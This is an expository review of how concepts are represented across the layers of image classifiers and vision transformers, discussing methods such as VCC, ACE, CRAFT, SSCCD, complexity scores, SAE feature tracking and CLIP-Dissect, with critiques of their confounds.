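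To see how much this could matter, suppose the method cut every segment in two at each step, regardless of the activations. If it started with halves of the image, the average segment would cover 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the image from the last layer to the first, which is close to the figures for ResNet50. Three rounds of halving shrink a segment by a factor of 8, and the actual factors are about 11 for ResNet50, 13 for VGG16, 7 for MViT and 5 for ViT-B.

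The amount of shrinkage is therefore more informative than its direction. Segments break up more towards the input in the two convolutional networks than in the two transformers, which fits the idea that attention lets early transformer layers represent larger regions. But part of this difference may come from grid size. The first of the four ResNet50 layers has 56 × 56 positions, enough for very small segments, while ViT-B has 14 × 14 patch tokens at every depth.

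Segment size also depends on which layers the researcher selects, because each later layer adds another round of cutting. A connectome built from all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16 would probably have smaller segments in the early layers than one built from four. Kowal and colleagues present the sizes mainly as a check on their segmentation and describe the match with receptive fields as "expected by design".

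### ACE: segments fixed before the network sees them

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), which uses segments that don't depend on the network. A standard image-processing algorithm creates them by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to try to capture textures, parts and whole objects. The 145 segments cover the image three times, so the average segment covers 3/145 of it, or 2.1%, which accounts for the figures of around 2% in the table. These figures vary slightly between layers, presumably because different segments survive the later clustering and pruning.

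In ACE, depth can therefore affect which segments belong together but has almost no effect on their size. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a single layer of Inception-V3, mixed_8, as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later layers at matching objects. Like VCC, ACE enlarges each segment to the full input size before clustering, which discards information about scale. One of its concepts contained car windows of two sizes, one twice as large as the other.

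People still found these concepts coherent. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. A set of segments can evidently look like a sensible concept even if its spatial extent doesn't indicate which layer it came from.

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) objects that ACE segments images without using the model, so the segments may not be meaningful units for the model. VCC addresses this by deriving segments from the network's own activations, but its top-down order introduces a new bias.

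### From about twenty concepts to two

Kowal and colleagues also counted the concepts for each class. In ResNet50, the average fell from 10.4 at the first of the four layers to 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 at the next three. They repeated the analysis with every layer of VGG16, MobileNetV3 (a small convolutional network) and MViT, averaging over ten classes. The count peaked at about 20 concepts, 30–40% of the way through each network, and fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background.

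Objects and backgrounds are about as coarse as concepts can be in spatial extent, but they may still be fine in other ways. For the class "jay", the last module of GoogLeNet had one concept for blue jays, one for other kinds of jay, and two for backgrounds. Each jay concept covers most of a bird but applies to only part of the class.

The counts also depend heavily on the clustering. K-means always starts with 25 clusters, so a peak of about 20 means that most clusters survived pruning at that depth, and the layer may well contain more than 20 concepts. Pruning is a bigger problem in the last layer. The minimum size of a cluster varies between layers according to

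$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004\,t}}$$

Kowal and colleagues say they vary the minimum because layers have different numbers of segments, so $t$ is presumably the number of segments in the layer. If the last layer divides each of the 50 images into two segments, then $t$ = 100 and a cluster needs about 9 segments to survive. But 25 clusters would average only 4 segments each, so most would have to disappear. If an early layer has 24 segments per image, then $t$ = 1,200 and the minimum is about 32, while the average cluster has 48 segments. Large clusters can survive at either depth, but the procedure makes a low cluster count much more likely in the last layer.

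The decline, if real, is in the number of concepts per class. It is compatible with Dorszewski and colleagues' finding that, in transformers, the number of distinct neuron labels across a whole dataset rises with depth. Early concepts for a tow truck, such as brown or a slanted line, can also apply to a church, but if each of a thousand classes had two concepts of its own in the final layer, that layer would have 2,000 concepts. Kowal and colleagues attribute the larger counts in early layers to features that many classes share.

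Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, do not restrict their analysis to single classes. They sample 50,000 activation vectors per layer, one from each image, and cluster each layer independently, so one layer's concepts don't have to fit inside another's. They set the number of concepts to eight times the layer's width, which gives 2,048 concepts in ResNet50's first group of blocks and 16,384 in its last. This increase with depth comes entirely from their rule. Their examples still show simple concepts contributing to more complex ones. For the house finch, which has red plumage, "red" in a lower layer contributes to "bird chest" in a higher one.

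A class-wise summary can also hide simple concepts in late layers. *FaCT* (2025) describes a version of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, in which concepts are part of the model's computation. Its late layers have concepts for baby faces and shorelines but also one for red surfaces, and the concepts vary in spatial extent and class specificity. A method that gives each class only an object and a background would have to include the red surface in one of them.

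### Measuring connections between layers

Kowal and colleagues connected concepts across layers by adapting Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates whether a concept raises the score of a class. Their version, interlayer TCAV (ITCAV), replaces the class score with closeness to a concept in a later layer.

Take a concept at layer $j$ and a later concept at layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer-$j$ activations of the earlier concept's segments from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, $V_j$, points towards the earlier concept. For each segment $x$ of the later concept, the method computes how a small step along $V_j$ would change the distance between the activation at layer $l$ and the later concept's centre $q_l$:

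$$S(x) = \nabla \lVert f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l \rVert_2 \cdot V_j$$

Here $f_j$ computes the activation at layer $j$, and $f_l$ continues the computation from there to layer $l$. The gradient is with respect to the activation at layer $j$. The weight of the connection is the share of segments with a positive result:

$$e_{j \to l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in M_l : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{\left|M_l\right|}$$

where $M_l$ is the set of the later concept's segments. If a step towards "wheel" brings 30 of the 40 segments of "wheel on the road" closer to that concept's centre, the weight should be 0.75.

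The published formula appears to have the wrong sign for this. When the activation moves closer to $q_l$, the distance decreases and $S(x)$ is negative, but it should be positive according to the accompanying explanation. Kowal and colleagues probably meant to take the gradient of the negative distance, which would fix the sign. The weight measures how often an earlier concept helps, not how much. They repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep only weights that differ significantly from 0.5, since a direction unrelated to the later concept should help about half the time.

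Two checks support the concepts and weights. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations lowered the network's accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. Segments from concepts with stronger paths to the class also tended to score higher for that class on their own.

When Kowal and colleagues analyzed four layers per network, the early layers had many concepts with weak connections and the later layers had fewer concepts with stronger ones. In ResNet50, the average connection weight was 0.41 at the first layer and 0.92 between the last layer and the class score. However, this pattern depends on which layers are analyzed. When they used every layer, the average weights in VGG16 decreased in later layers, those in MobileNetV3 dropped sharply just before the final layer, and those in MViT stayed about the same.

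### Convolutional networks, transformers and training

Architectures differ most clearly in how concepts combine. The branching factor, roughly the number of connections per concept, decreases with depth in convolutional networks but stays about the same in transformers until the final layer. Transformers also have more varied weights between the last concepts and the class score, so some of those concepts matter much more than others. Kowal and colleagues suggest this may help explain why transformers classify images more accurately, but they did not test the idea.

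The late concepts in the convolutional networks tend to cover either the whole object or the whole background. In the connectome of a ViT for the class "snowmobile", the last of the four layers has some concepts that cover small patches and others that cover entire images. Concept sizes in ViT-B therefore probably vary widely around the 54.1% average. In a comparison on a single class, tow trucks, more than half of the concepts in the last two layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network, were about the background, compared with one in MViT, a transformer.

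The training method affects the early layers most. Kowal and colleagues examined versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which the photographs keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. They also examined versions trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. Both kinds of training produced fewer low-level concepts than ordinary training, probably because stylised images make texture unreliable and SimCLR alters the colours of its training images, so neither network can depend as much on those cues. As with the self-supervised networks in Network Dissection, training the same architecture differently changed the concepts at a given depth.

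Training on images with captions made less difference. A ResNet50 trained with CLIP, which learns to match images to text, had 11.1 concepts per class at the first layer and 2.4 at the last, compared with 10.4 and 3.0 for the version trained on ImageNet labels.

### CRAFT: looking for sub-concepts in an earlier layer

If late concepts are broad and earlier ones narrower, a researcher who can't interpret a late concept could look for its components in an earlier layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method, CRAFT, and tested it on people.

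CRAFT takes random crops from images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not the network is right. It averages each crop's activations at a late layer over all positions, which gives a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. NMF, which allows no negative numbers, then approximates $A$ as $UW^{\top}$, where each column of $W$ is a concept and $U_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in crop $i$. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. If concept $j$ is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest values of $U_{ij}$ and factorises their activations from an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts.

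The reasoning is that a classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, so its representations of images from the same class become more similar with depth. Parts that were distinct in an earlier layer, such as a parachute's canopy and the person hanging from it, may then merge into a single direction.

Fel and colleagues recruited 36 machine-learning practitioners and 37 people without that expertise. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and picked out the one that belonged to a different concept. In the other, they saw one crop and decided whether it fit better with a concept or with one of its sub-concepts.

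| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop among sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in finding the odd crop was statistically significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). Both groups clearly preferred sub-concepts.

These results show that the whole procedure gives more coherent groups, but not that the earlier layer is the reason. The second factorisation further divides a tenth of the crops, all of which already share a concept. That would probably produce narrower groups at any layer, and a crop usually appears to fit better in a narrow group that contains it than in a broad one. Isolating the effect of depth would require factorising the same crops again at the original late layer and comparing the two sets of sub-concepts.

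When Fel and colleagues applied CRAFT to an untrained ResNet50 with random weights, the concepts it found for chain saws mostly reflected the distribution of colours in the crops. A group of crops with similar colours is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned a colour concept.

### SSCCD: the same police van at two depths

SSCCD, a method by Vielhaben and colleagues, clusters the activation vectors from individual positions in a layer, without needing segments or crops. It expresses each vector as a combination of a few others and groups the vectors that help to reconstruct one another. It then finds the main directions within each cluster, and the space they span is the concept.

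A concept with several directions can include more variety than a concept with one. In photographs of basketball, SSCCD put shirts of different colours into one concept, while principal component analysis split them up because it gives each concept only one direction.

SSCCD can also test whether a concept is specific to one class, which class-wise methods usually don't do. Vielhaben and colleagues extracted concepts from VGG16 separately for beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks. The wheel concepts from the four classes were very similar and also picked out wheels in images of the other classes. A concept found in images of one class may therefore be much less specific to that class than it appears.

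Vielhaben and colleagues compared concepts for police vans in the last two blocks of ResNet50. Concepts in the final block each covered several components. One included the upper part of the van, with its bodywork and windows, and buildings behind it. Concepts in the penultimate block corresponded to single parts, such as the car body, emergency lights or tyres.

This agrees with the VCC results without relying on nested segments, but it comes from one illustrated class and has its own confound. The final block has a 7 × 7 grid of positions and the penultimate block a 14 × 14 grid, so the method must enlarge the final block's concept maps twice as much to fit the image. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of the difference. Reducing the penultimate grid to 7 × 7 before clustering would show how much.

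The Visual Concept Connectome paper also varied the number of concepts for police vans from two to seven while staying at the last convolutional layer of VGG16. As the number increased, new concepts appeared and existing ones split into finer ones. With five concepts, VGG16 seemed to lack the "emergency lights" concept found in ResNet50, but with more than five, VGG16 had that concept too. An automatic rule for choosing the number would have stopped at two.

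## Simple features in late layers: ResNet50 and a transformer followed through training

*FaCT* reports a concept for red surfaces in a late layer, which suggests that some concepts in a network's last layers are simple, but one example can't show how common they are.

Whether late layers contain simple features depends partly on what it means for a concept to be "in" a layer. A layer computes a concept if its own operations produce it from simpler inputs. The concept is readable at a layer if a simple decoder, usually a linear one, can recover it from the activations there. The network uses the concept at a layer if changing it there would change the output. A concept can be computed, readable, and used at very different depths. For example, a network might compute "red" in its first few layers, keep it readable to the end, and use it only to tell fire engines from other trucks. Most of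 the available experiments measure readability, which is the easiest of the three to test.

### A complexity score based on linear decoding

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied the penultimate layer of a ResNet50. They trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), to 78.9% accuracy. They extracted features with NMF, as CRAFT does, but learned one dictionary from all 1.2 million training images instead of one per class. The layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, which gave them about 58 million activation vectors. The dictionary had 10,000 features, ten for each class and almost five times the number of channels. When they replaced the activations with reconstructions from the dictionary, over 99% of predictions stayed the same.

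To score the complexity of a feature, they needed a measure of how hard it is to extract. Ordinary mutual information doesn't work, because it ignores the effort of decoding. An encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but no simple decoder could find the sky in it. V-information counts only what a chosen family of decoders, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid a)$$

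Here $z$ is the feature's value for an image and $a$ is the image's activation at some layer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the lowest average error (as a negative log-probability) with which a decoder in the family can predict $z$ without seeing $a$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid a)$ is the lowest it can reach with $a$. Fel and colleagues used linear decoders and assumed normally distributed errors with a variance of ½. Each error term then reduces to a squared error plus a constant, and the difference between them is

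$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(a \to z) = \mathrm{Var}(z)\, R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the best linear decoder predicts. The complexity score averages this quantity over the network's $n$ layers and subtracts it from 1:

$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

with $f_\ell(x)$ for the activation of image $x$ at layer $\ell$. A score near 0 means that the feature is readable almost from the start, and a score near 1 means that it is hardly readable until the end. (One sentence in the paper has the scale the wrong way round, but the formula and the appendix agree.)

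Suppose a network has four layers and two features with a variance of 1. If linear decoders predict 70%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the variance of "sky" at the four layers, the average is 0.875 and the complexity is about 0.13. If they predict 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the variance of "whiskers", the complexity is 0.65. The decoders predict both features fully at the last layer, so the scores differ only because of the earlier layers.

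The score estimates how much computation a feature needs from how well a linear decoder can read it at each layer. If an early layer encodes the feature nonlinearly, the score will be too high, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on the feature's variance. They expect a variance of about 1, but a feature with a variance of 0.5 could never score below 0.5, however early it became readable.

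### Colours and whiskers in the same layer

Fel and colleagues scored all 10,000 features on 20,000 validation images. They then grouped the features into 150 clusters of similar directions and inspected 30 clusters of varying complexity.

| Complexity | What the features respond to |
|---|---|
| Low | Sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | Low-quality images, people, trademarks |
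| High | Ears, curves, insect legs, whiskers |

The layer just before the classifier therefore contains colours and lines as well as animal parts. The table doesn't show how common the simple features are, because the 30 clusters were deliberately selected from across the range.

A feature's complexity doesn't always match its semantic level. The watermark features are simple and the curve features are complex, even though a watermark is more meaningful than a curve. The complexity of the curve features is surprising because InceptionV1 has good curve detectors only a third of the way through the network. The late "curve" features in ResNet50 may respond to something more specific, such as a curve on a certain kind of object. People named the features by looking at images optimised to activate each one, and such images might not reveal the difference.

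Complexity seems more closely related to class specificity. Animal features tend to be complex, perhaps because ImageNet requires fine distinctions between species and breeds. Many of these features form tight groups that belong to one broad category. Features for grass, waves and low image quality are less complex and occur across many categories.

### How simple features reach the last layer

ResNet50 consists mainly of sixteen residual blocks, which have the same additive form as the blocks of a transformer:

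$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell\big(f_\ell(x)\big)$$

The first term is a shortcut that copies the old activations, or applies a learned linear map to them where the number of channels changes. The second term is the block's new computation.

Fel and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the final value of each of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activations on both paths at every block. CKA is high when the same pairs of images are similar in both sets of activations. The shortcut carried nearly all the information about simple features from about the third block onwards, while the similarity for complex features built up gradually on both paths.

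They repeated the analysis with V-information on another ResNet50, using a new dictionary, and found the same overall pattern. The new computation in the early blocks carried a lot of information about simple features, and less in later blocks. This fits with the early blocks computing these features and the later blocks mostly passing them on.

A dictionary from the penultimate layer can't show how many simple concepts the network computed early and then discarded, because those concepts would be missing from its 10,000 features. The results show that some simple concepts persist to that layer, but not that most do.

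### Importance and training time

The class scores are a linear function of the penultimate layer's activations, so how much the network uses a feature is easy to measure there. Each feature's contribution to a score is its value times a fixed weight, and Fel and colleagues defined its importance as the average size of this contribution. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relationship with complexity. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple.

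Some features are important because they lower the score of a class, as a feature for green grass could do for "snowmobile". Most of these features are simple too. Complex features contribute little individually but matter as a group. When Fel and colleagues removed features step by step, starting with the most complex, the network's performance fell noticeably.

They also scored when each of the final features first became readable during training. This score has the same form as $K$ but averages over epochs at the penultimate layer instead of over the layers of the finished network. The correlation between the two scores was close to 0.5, so features that need more layers also tend to appear later in training. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found a compatible order in the last two stages of a ResNet50, which were very sensitive to texture at first and shifted towards shape during training.

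Differences in the features' variance may partly explain these relationships. If a feature varies less than others, the formula gives it a higher complexity score and a later training time, and it also tends to contribute less to the class scores. Frequency could have a similar effect, since a feature that occurs in more images has a higher average contribution. Fel and colleagues mention frequency as a possible explanation for some of their results.

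Another problem is that a late layer may represent simple features more strongly than their role in the network justifies. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It output both perfectly on new data, but in its penultimate layer the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. The imbalance shrank when the network learned the nonlinear property first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that such biases remain even after a network has learned all the properties.

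NMF and SAEs both minimise squared reconstruction error, and capturing a property that accounts for half the variance reduces that error more than capturing one that accounts for a twentieth. A dictionary from a late layer may therefore contain too many simple features and miss some complex ones that are equally important to the network.

Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. The features' average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it unexpectedly fell as training continued. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. They also note that the assumption behind the complexity score clearly fails early in training, when layers may not yet represent features linearly. Some of the fall could therefore come from features becoming easier to read linearly at the same layers.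 The top 1% may also have become simpler because it contained different features at each epoch.

### Following individual features through a transformer's training

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked individual features instead. They trained a ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks and a width of 192, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. They trained separate SAEs on the CLS token at each layer and at many points in training. The SAEs at every depth had the same dictionary size, 960 features (an expansion factor of 5), and the same sparsity, an average of 32 active features per image.

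Two SAEs don't number their features in the same order, so following a feature requires a way to recognise it elsewhere. Järve and colleagues start with a feature $k$ from one layer and epoch, $\mathcal{A}$, and record its activation on every image in a test set. They then look for it at another layer and epoch, $\mathcal{B}$, in two ways:

1. They apply the SAE from $\mathcal{A}$ to the activations at $\mathcal{B}$ and check whether feature $k$ ranks the images in the same order as before. This can fail if the network still has the feature but has moved it to a different direction.
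2. They take the SAE trained at $\mathcal{B}$ and find the feature whose ranking of the images is most similar. This can fail if that SAE happened not to learn the feature.

The final score is the larger of the two rank correlations:

$$r_k = \max\Big(\rho\big(z_k^{\mathcal{A}},\, z_k^{\mathcal{B}\leftarrow\mathcal{A}}\big),\ \max_j\, \rho\big(z_k^{\mathcal{A}},\, z_j^{\mathcal{B}}\big)\Big)$$

where $z_k^{\mathcal{B}\leftarrow\mathcal{A}}$ contains the activations from the first test and $z_j^{\mathcal{B}}$ those of feature $j$ in the second SAE. Repeating this for every layer and epoch gives a map of where the feature is detectable. Järve and colleagues discard scores below half of the best match and compute the feature's average layer at each epoch, with more weight on layers with higher scores. The drift is the average layer at the end of the feature's active period minus the average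 layer at the start. A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread widely across the network.

At any starting layer and epoch, no more than about 4% of features moved deeper. More moved towards the input, mainly in the first part of training. The largest average drift was about 2.5 layers towards the input, a fifth of the network's depth. Features from deeper layers settled earlier and moved less.

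This result fits the idea of sedimentation, and the method avoids one of the idea's weaknesses by following the same feature over time. But Järve and colleagues didn't measure importance, so they can't confirm that the important features are the ones that move. A feature's average layer can also shift while the feature remains in the later layers. Features from the first layer became detectable over a wider range of layers as training went on, which they suggest may be due to the residual connections.

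They also sorted features by class specificity. A feature counted as class-specific if its activation for the top class was more than twice its activation for any other class, and as superclass-specific if it responded to a small group of related classes. The totals are larger than the 960 features of one SAE, so they presumably combine several layers.

| Epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Total | Class-specific share |
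|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs, and even at the end about two thirds of the features were not specific to a class or superclass. A feature's type had no notable relationship with its migration, which is evidence against the idea that general features moved towards the input while class-specific ones stayed near the output. The changes with depth are less clear than the changes over time, because the features' label entropy, another measure of class specificity, had opposite trends with depth on the two datasets tested.

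The matching method has a weakness that could affect all of these results. On average, only 32 of 960 features are active per image, so a typical feature is zero for about 97% of images and most of its ranking consists of ties. Järve and colleagues note that ties can distort the correlation. Choosing the best of 960 candidates also makes a coincidental match more likely. The researchers call for repeats with several random seeds. They also used only the CLS token, which leaves out patch tokens, where local colours and textures might behave differently.

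### Where probes can read a concept

A simpler way to locate a concept is to choose it in advance and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect it at each layer. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this for two concepts in ResNet-18, a smaller residual network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. One concept was "snakes", which covers 17 ImageNet classes. The other was fine detail next to a smooth area, the pattern that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to.

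The snake probe's accuracy rose steadily with depth. The high-low frequency probe was most accurate at intermediate layers. Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers absorb this pattern into concepts related to the classes. So even with residual connections, some low-level concepts become harder for a probe to detect. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the probe had only 20 validation images, so each image changes its accuracy by five percentage points. The curve averages results from five separately trained networks, but all five used the same 20 images.

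The name of a probe can also be misleading. Konz and colleagues estimated which of the network's training images most influenced each probe. For the snake probe, these were images with snake-like textures at an early layer and images of whole snakes at deeper layers. A probe can apparently succeed at an early layer by detecting a simpler concept that often accompanies the one it is named after.

Colours also become less prominent in late layers. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) compared five blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that the second was best for classifying colours and the fourth for textures. By the fifth block, images of the same colour no longer formed clear groups. This is compatible with the sky and grass features in the penultimate layer, because a colour can remain readable along one direction even if other properties determine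 which images are close together.

A property can be readable from a network's layers even if the network never learned it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours and tested networks with random weights. Linear decoders could identify the colour perfectly from the final convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from a late layer of an untrained ResNet-50. They identified shape and texture less accurately, but still well above chance. Some of the simple information in a trained network's late layers may therefore have been present before training and never removed. Training networks to classify only one of the three properties made the other two less readable than before, though still above chance.

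The relationship with depth can look different in a network that doesn't end in a classifier. Stable Diffusion generates images by gradually removing noise with a network called a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the grid and the second half enlarges it, with a bottleneck between them. In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested how well they could predict 45 properties from each block of the U-Net. The properties came from a model of how people judge the similarity of 1,854 object images, and each had a label such as "green" or "circular".

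Most properties were easiest to read at the second up-sampling block, the seventh of nine blocks. The main exceptions were red, green and yellow, which were easier to read at shallower layers. Apart from these colours, there was little sign that different kinds of concepts belong at different depths. The bottleneck wasn't the best place to read these properties, although earlier work on smaller diffusion models had found meaningful directions there.

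These results were for images with 20% noise. When the noise exceeded 50%, colours became more readable in and around the bottleneck. Linhardt and colleagues infer that these inner layers need colour information only in the early steps of generation, when the image is still mostly noise. So the best layer for reading a concept can change with the input, even though the weights stay the same.

### From readable to used

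A network can also make little use of a concept that is easy to decode from its activations. ImageNet-trained networks tend to classify by texture when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether such networks still represent the shape. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, linear decoders identified the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, even though the network's decisions favoured texture. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in the layers closest to the output.

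*FaCT* ensures that the network uses the concepts by building them into it. Its B-cos layers are designed so that the whole computation for a given image amounts to a single linear map. An SAE at a chosen layer replaces the activations with their reconstruction, so everything after that layer depends only on the SAE's concepts. Each class score is then an exact sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the SAE is at an early layer.

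The early concepts in DenseNet-121 include red dots, green backgrounds, curves, tiles and the legs of small animals. The late ones include baby faces, shorelines, arches, ping-pong balls and red surfaces. The late concepts seem to have a higher semantic level on average, but they still include a colour, and the early ones already include an animal part. Similarly, the ninth of ten blocks in the vision transformer has concepts for both bright yellow and the beak of a junco, a small songbird.

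Concepts within a layer also differ in how class-specific they are. In the DenseNet, a concept for fox heads belongs to just two classes, while one for animal eyes covers many species. Both the intermediate and late blocks contain class-specific concepts and concepts shared by many classes, but shared concepts make up a larger proportion of the intermediate block.

In one example, an early concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a late wheel concept. These figures show that the network uses simple concepts from an early layer, but not how deep into the network they remain separate. The yellow might reach the classifier as a colour, or a later layer might combine it with a shape into a concept for part of a bus.

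The red surface is better evidence that a simple concept can survive to the end, because it comes from an SAE on the last block. The researchers also trained their SAEs mostly on image positions that contributed strongly to the predicted class, so the classifier is more likely to use the concept, and the concept is less likely to be a leftover like the colours in an untrained network. That choice also makes the SAEs less suitable for estimating how many simple concepts a late layer contains, since they may underrepresent any that the classifier ignores. The SAE settings also vary with depth. The SAE for the second of the DenseNet's four blocks has 8,192 features with 32 active at a time, while the one for the last block has 16,384 with 16 active.

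## Neuron labels across four vision transformers

Receptive fields don't limit the early layers of a vision transformer, so if those layers still represent colours and the late layers represent objects, something else must explain the difference. It could be limited computation, since a token leaving the first block has passed through only one attention step and one small MLP.

### How far early attention reaches

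Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention heads reach by averaging the distance between a token's patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. This distance increased with depth. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that in the lowest layers of ViTs trained on about 300 million images, some heads attended mainly to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and were much less accurate. With enough data, a transformer can therefore learn the local processing that is built into the early layers of a convolutional network.

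Raghu and colleagues also used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a network, and found that early and late layers were much more alike in ViTs than in ResNets. The residual stream seems to be the main cause. When the researchers trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Early and late neurons may still respond to different concepts, because CKA compares whole layers and can stay high if a late layer keeps the early information and adds to it.

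In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images that strongly activate individual neurons. With depth, the images progressed from edges and textures to parts and then objects, much as in convolutional networks. Many neurons also responded locally, although they had access to the whole image. One in the fifth layer was active on the gravel around a lizard but not on the lizard. These pictures were selected, so they don't show how many neurons of each kind a layer contains.

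### Labelling a neuron with CLIP

Dorszewski and colleagues provided such counts with CLIP-Dissect, a method that Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had tested mainly on convolutional networks. It relies on CLIP, whose image and text encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so CLIP can score how well any word fits any image. Unlike Network Dissection, the method needs no labelled images, only a set of pictures and a list of words:

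1. Run every picture and every word through CLIP. The inner product of their vectors shows how well they match.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record one activation per neuron for each picture.
3. Give each neuron the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most.

The third step uses a score called SoftWPMI, a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. For word $t$ and neuron $k$ it is

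$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$, out of all the words, for picture $x$. $B_k$ is the set of pictures that show the neuron's concept. Nobody knows exactly which pictures belong to it, so Oikarinen and Weng give each picture a probability of belonging, which falls from 0.998 for the most activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. If CLIP gives "zebra" a probability of 0.01 for the top picture, the expression inside the logarithm is about 0.012. The same probability for the hundredth picture gives about 0.04, so a poor match there lowers the word's score less.

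The last term, with $\lambda$ = 1, lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in the same layer, because $p(t)$ is the word's average fit over all neurons in that layer. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer. If many of them respond to animals, "animal" gets a lower score, and a narrower word such as "spaniel" may score higher, even for a neuron that responds to animals in general.

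### From colours to organisms

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the output neurons of the MLP in every block of four ViTs. Each model has 12 blocks, with 768 of these neurons per block. One model learned to classify labelled images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels, and CLIP's image encoder learned from images with captions. The fourth, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to fill in hidden parts of images. To label the neurons, the researchers used 113,305 images from ImageNet's validation set and Broden, and the 20,000 most common English words.

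The researchers kept a label only if its score was above the average for its layer. This threshold averaged about 0.17 for three of the models and 0.21 for DINOv2, and it left each model with an average of 309 to 331 labelled neurons per layer. The labels included 1,450 different words, which the researchers sorted into nine categories using two chatbots and manual checks. The table leaves out three small categories (abstract words, names and unknown words).

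| Category | Different words | Where neurons with these labels are common |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | The largest category in the first layer, almost absent from the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | Early and middle layers, with some left in late layers |
| Objects and machines | 449 | Late layers |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | Late layers |
| Places and buildings | 270 | Roughly constant, except for a peak in DINOv2's middle layers |
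| Activities | 154 | Roughly constant, except in DINOv2's middle layers and CLIP's late layers |

The semantic level therefore rises with depth in all four models, although training affects which concepts are common. Textures and materials account for almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers. Activities account for about a quarter of those in CLIP's late layers, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

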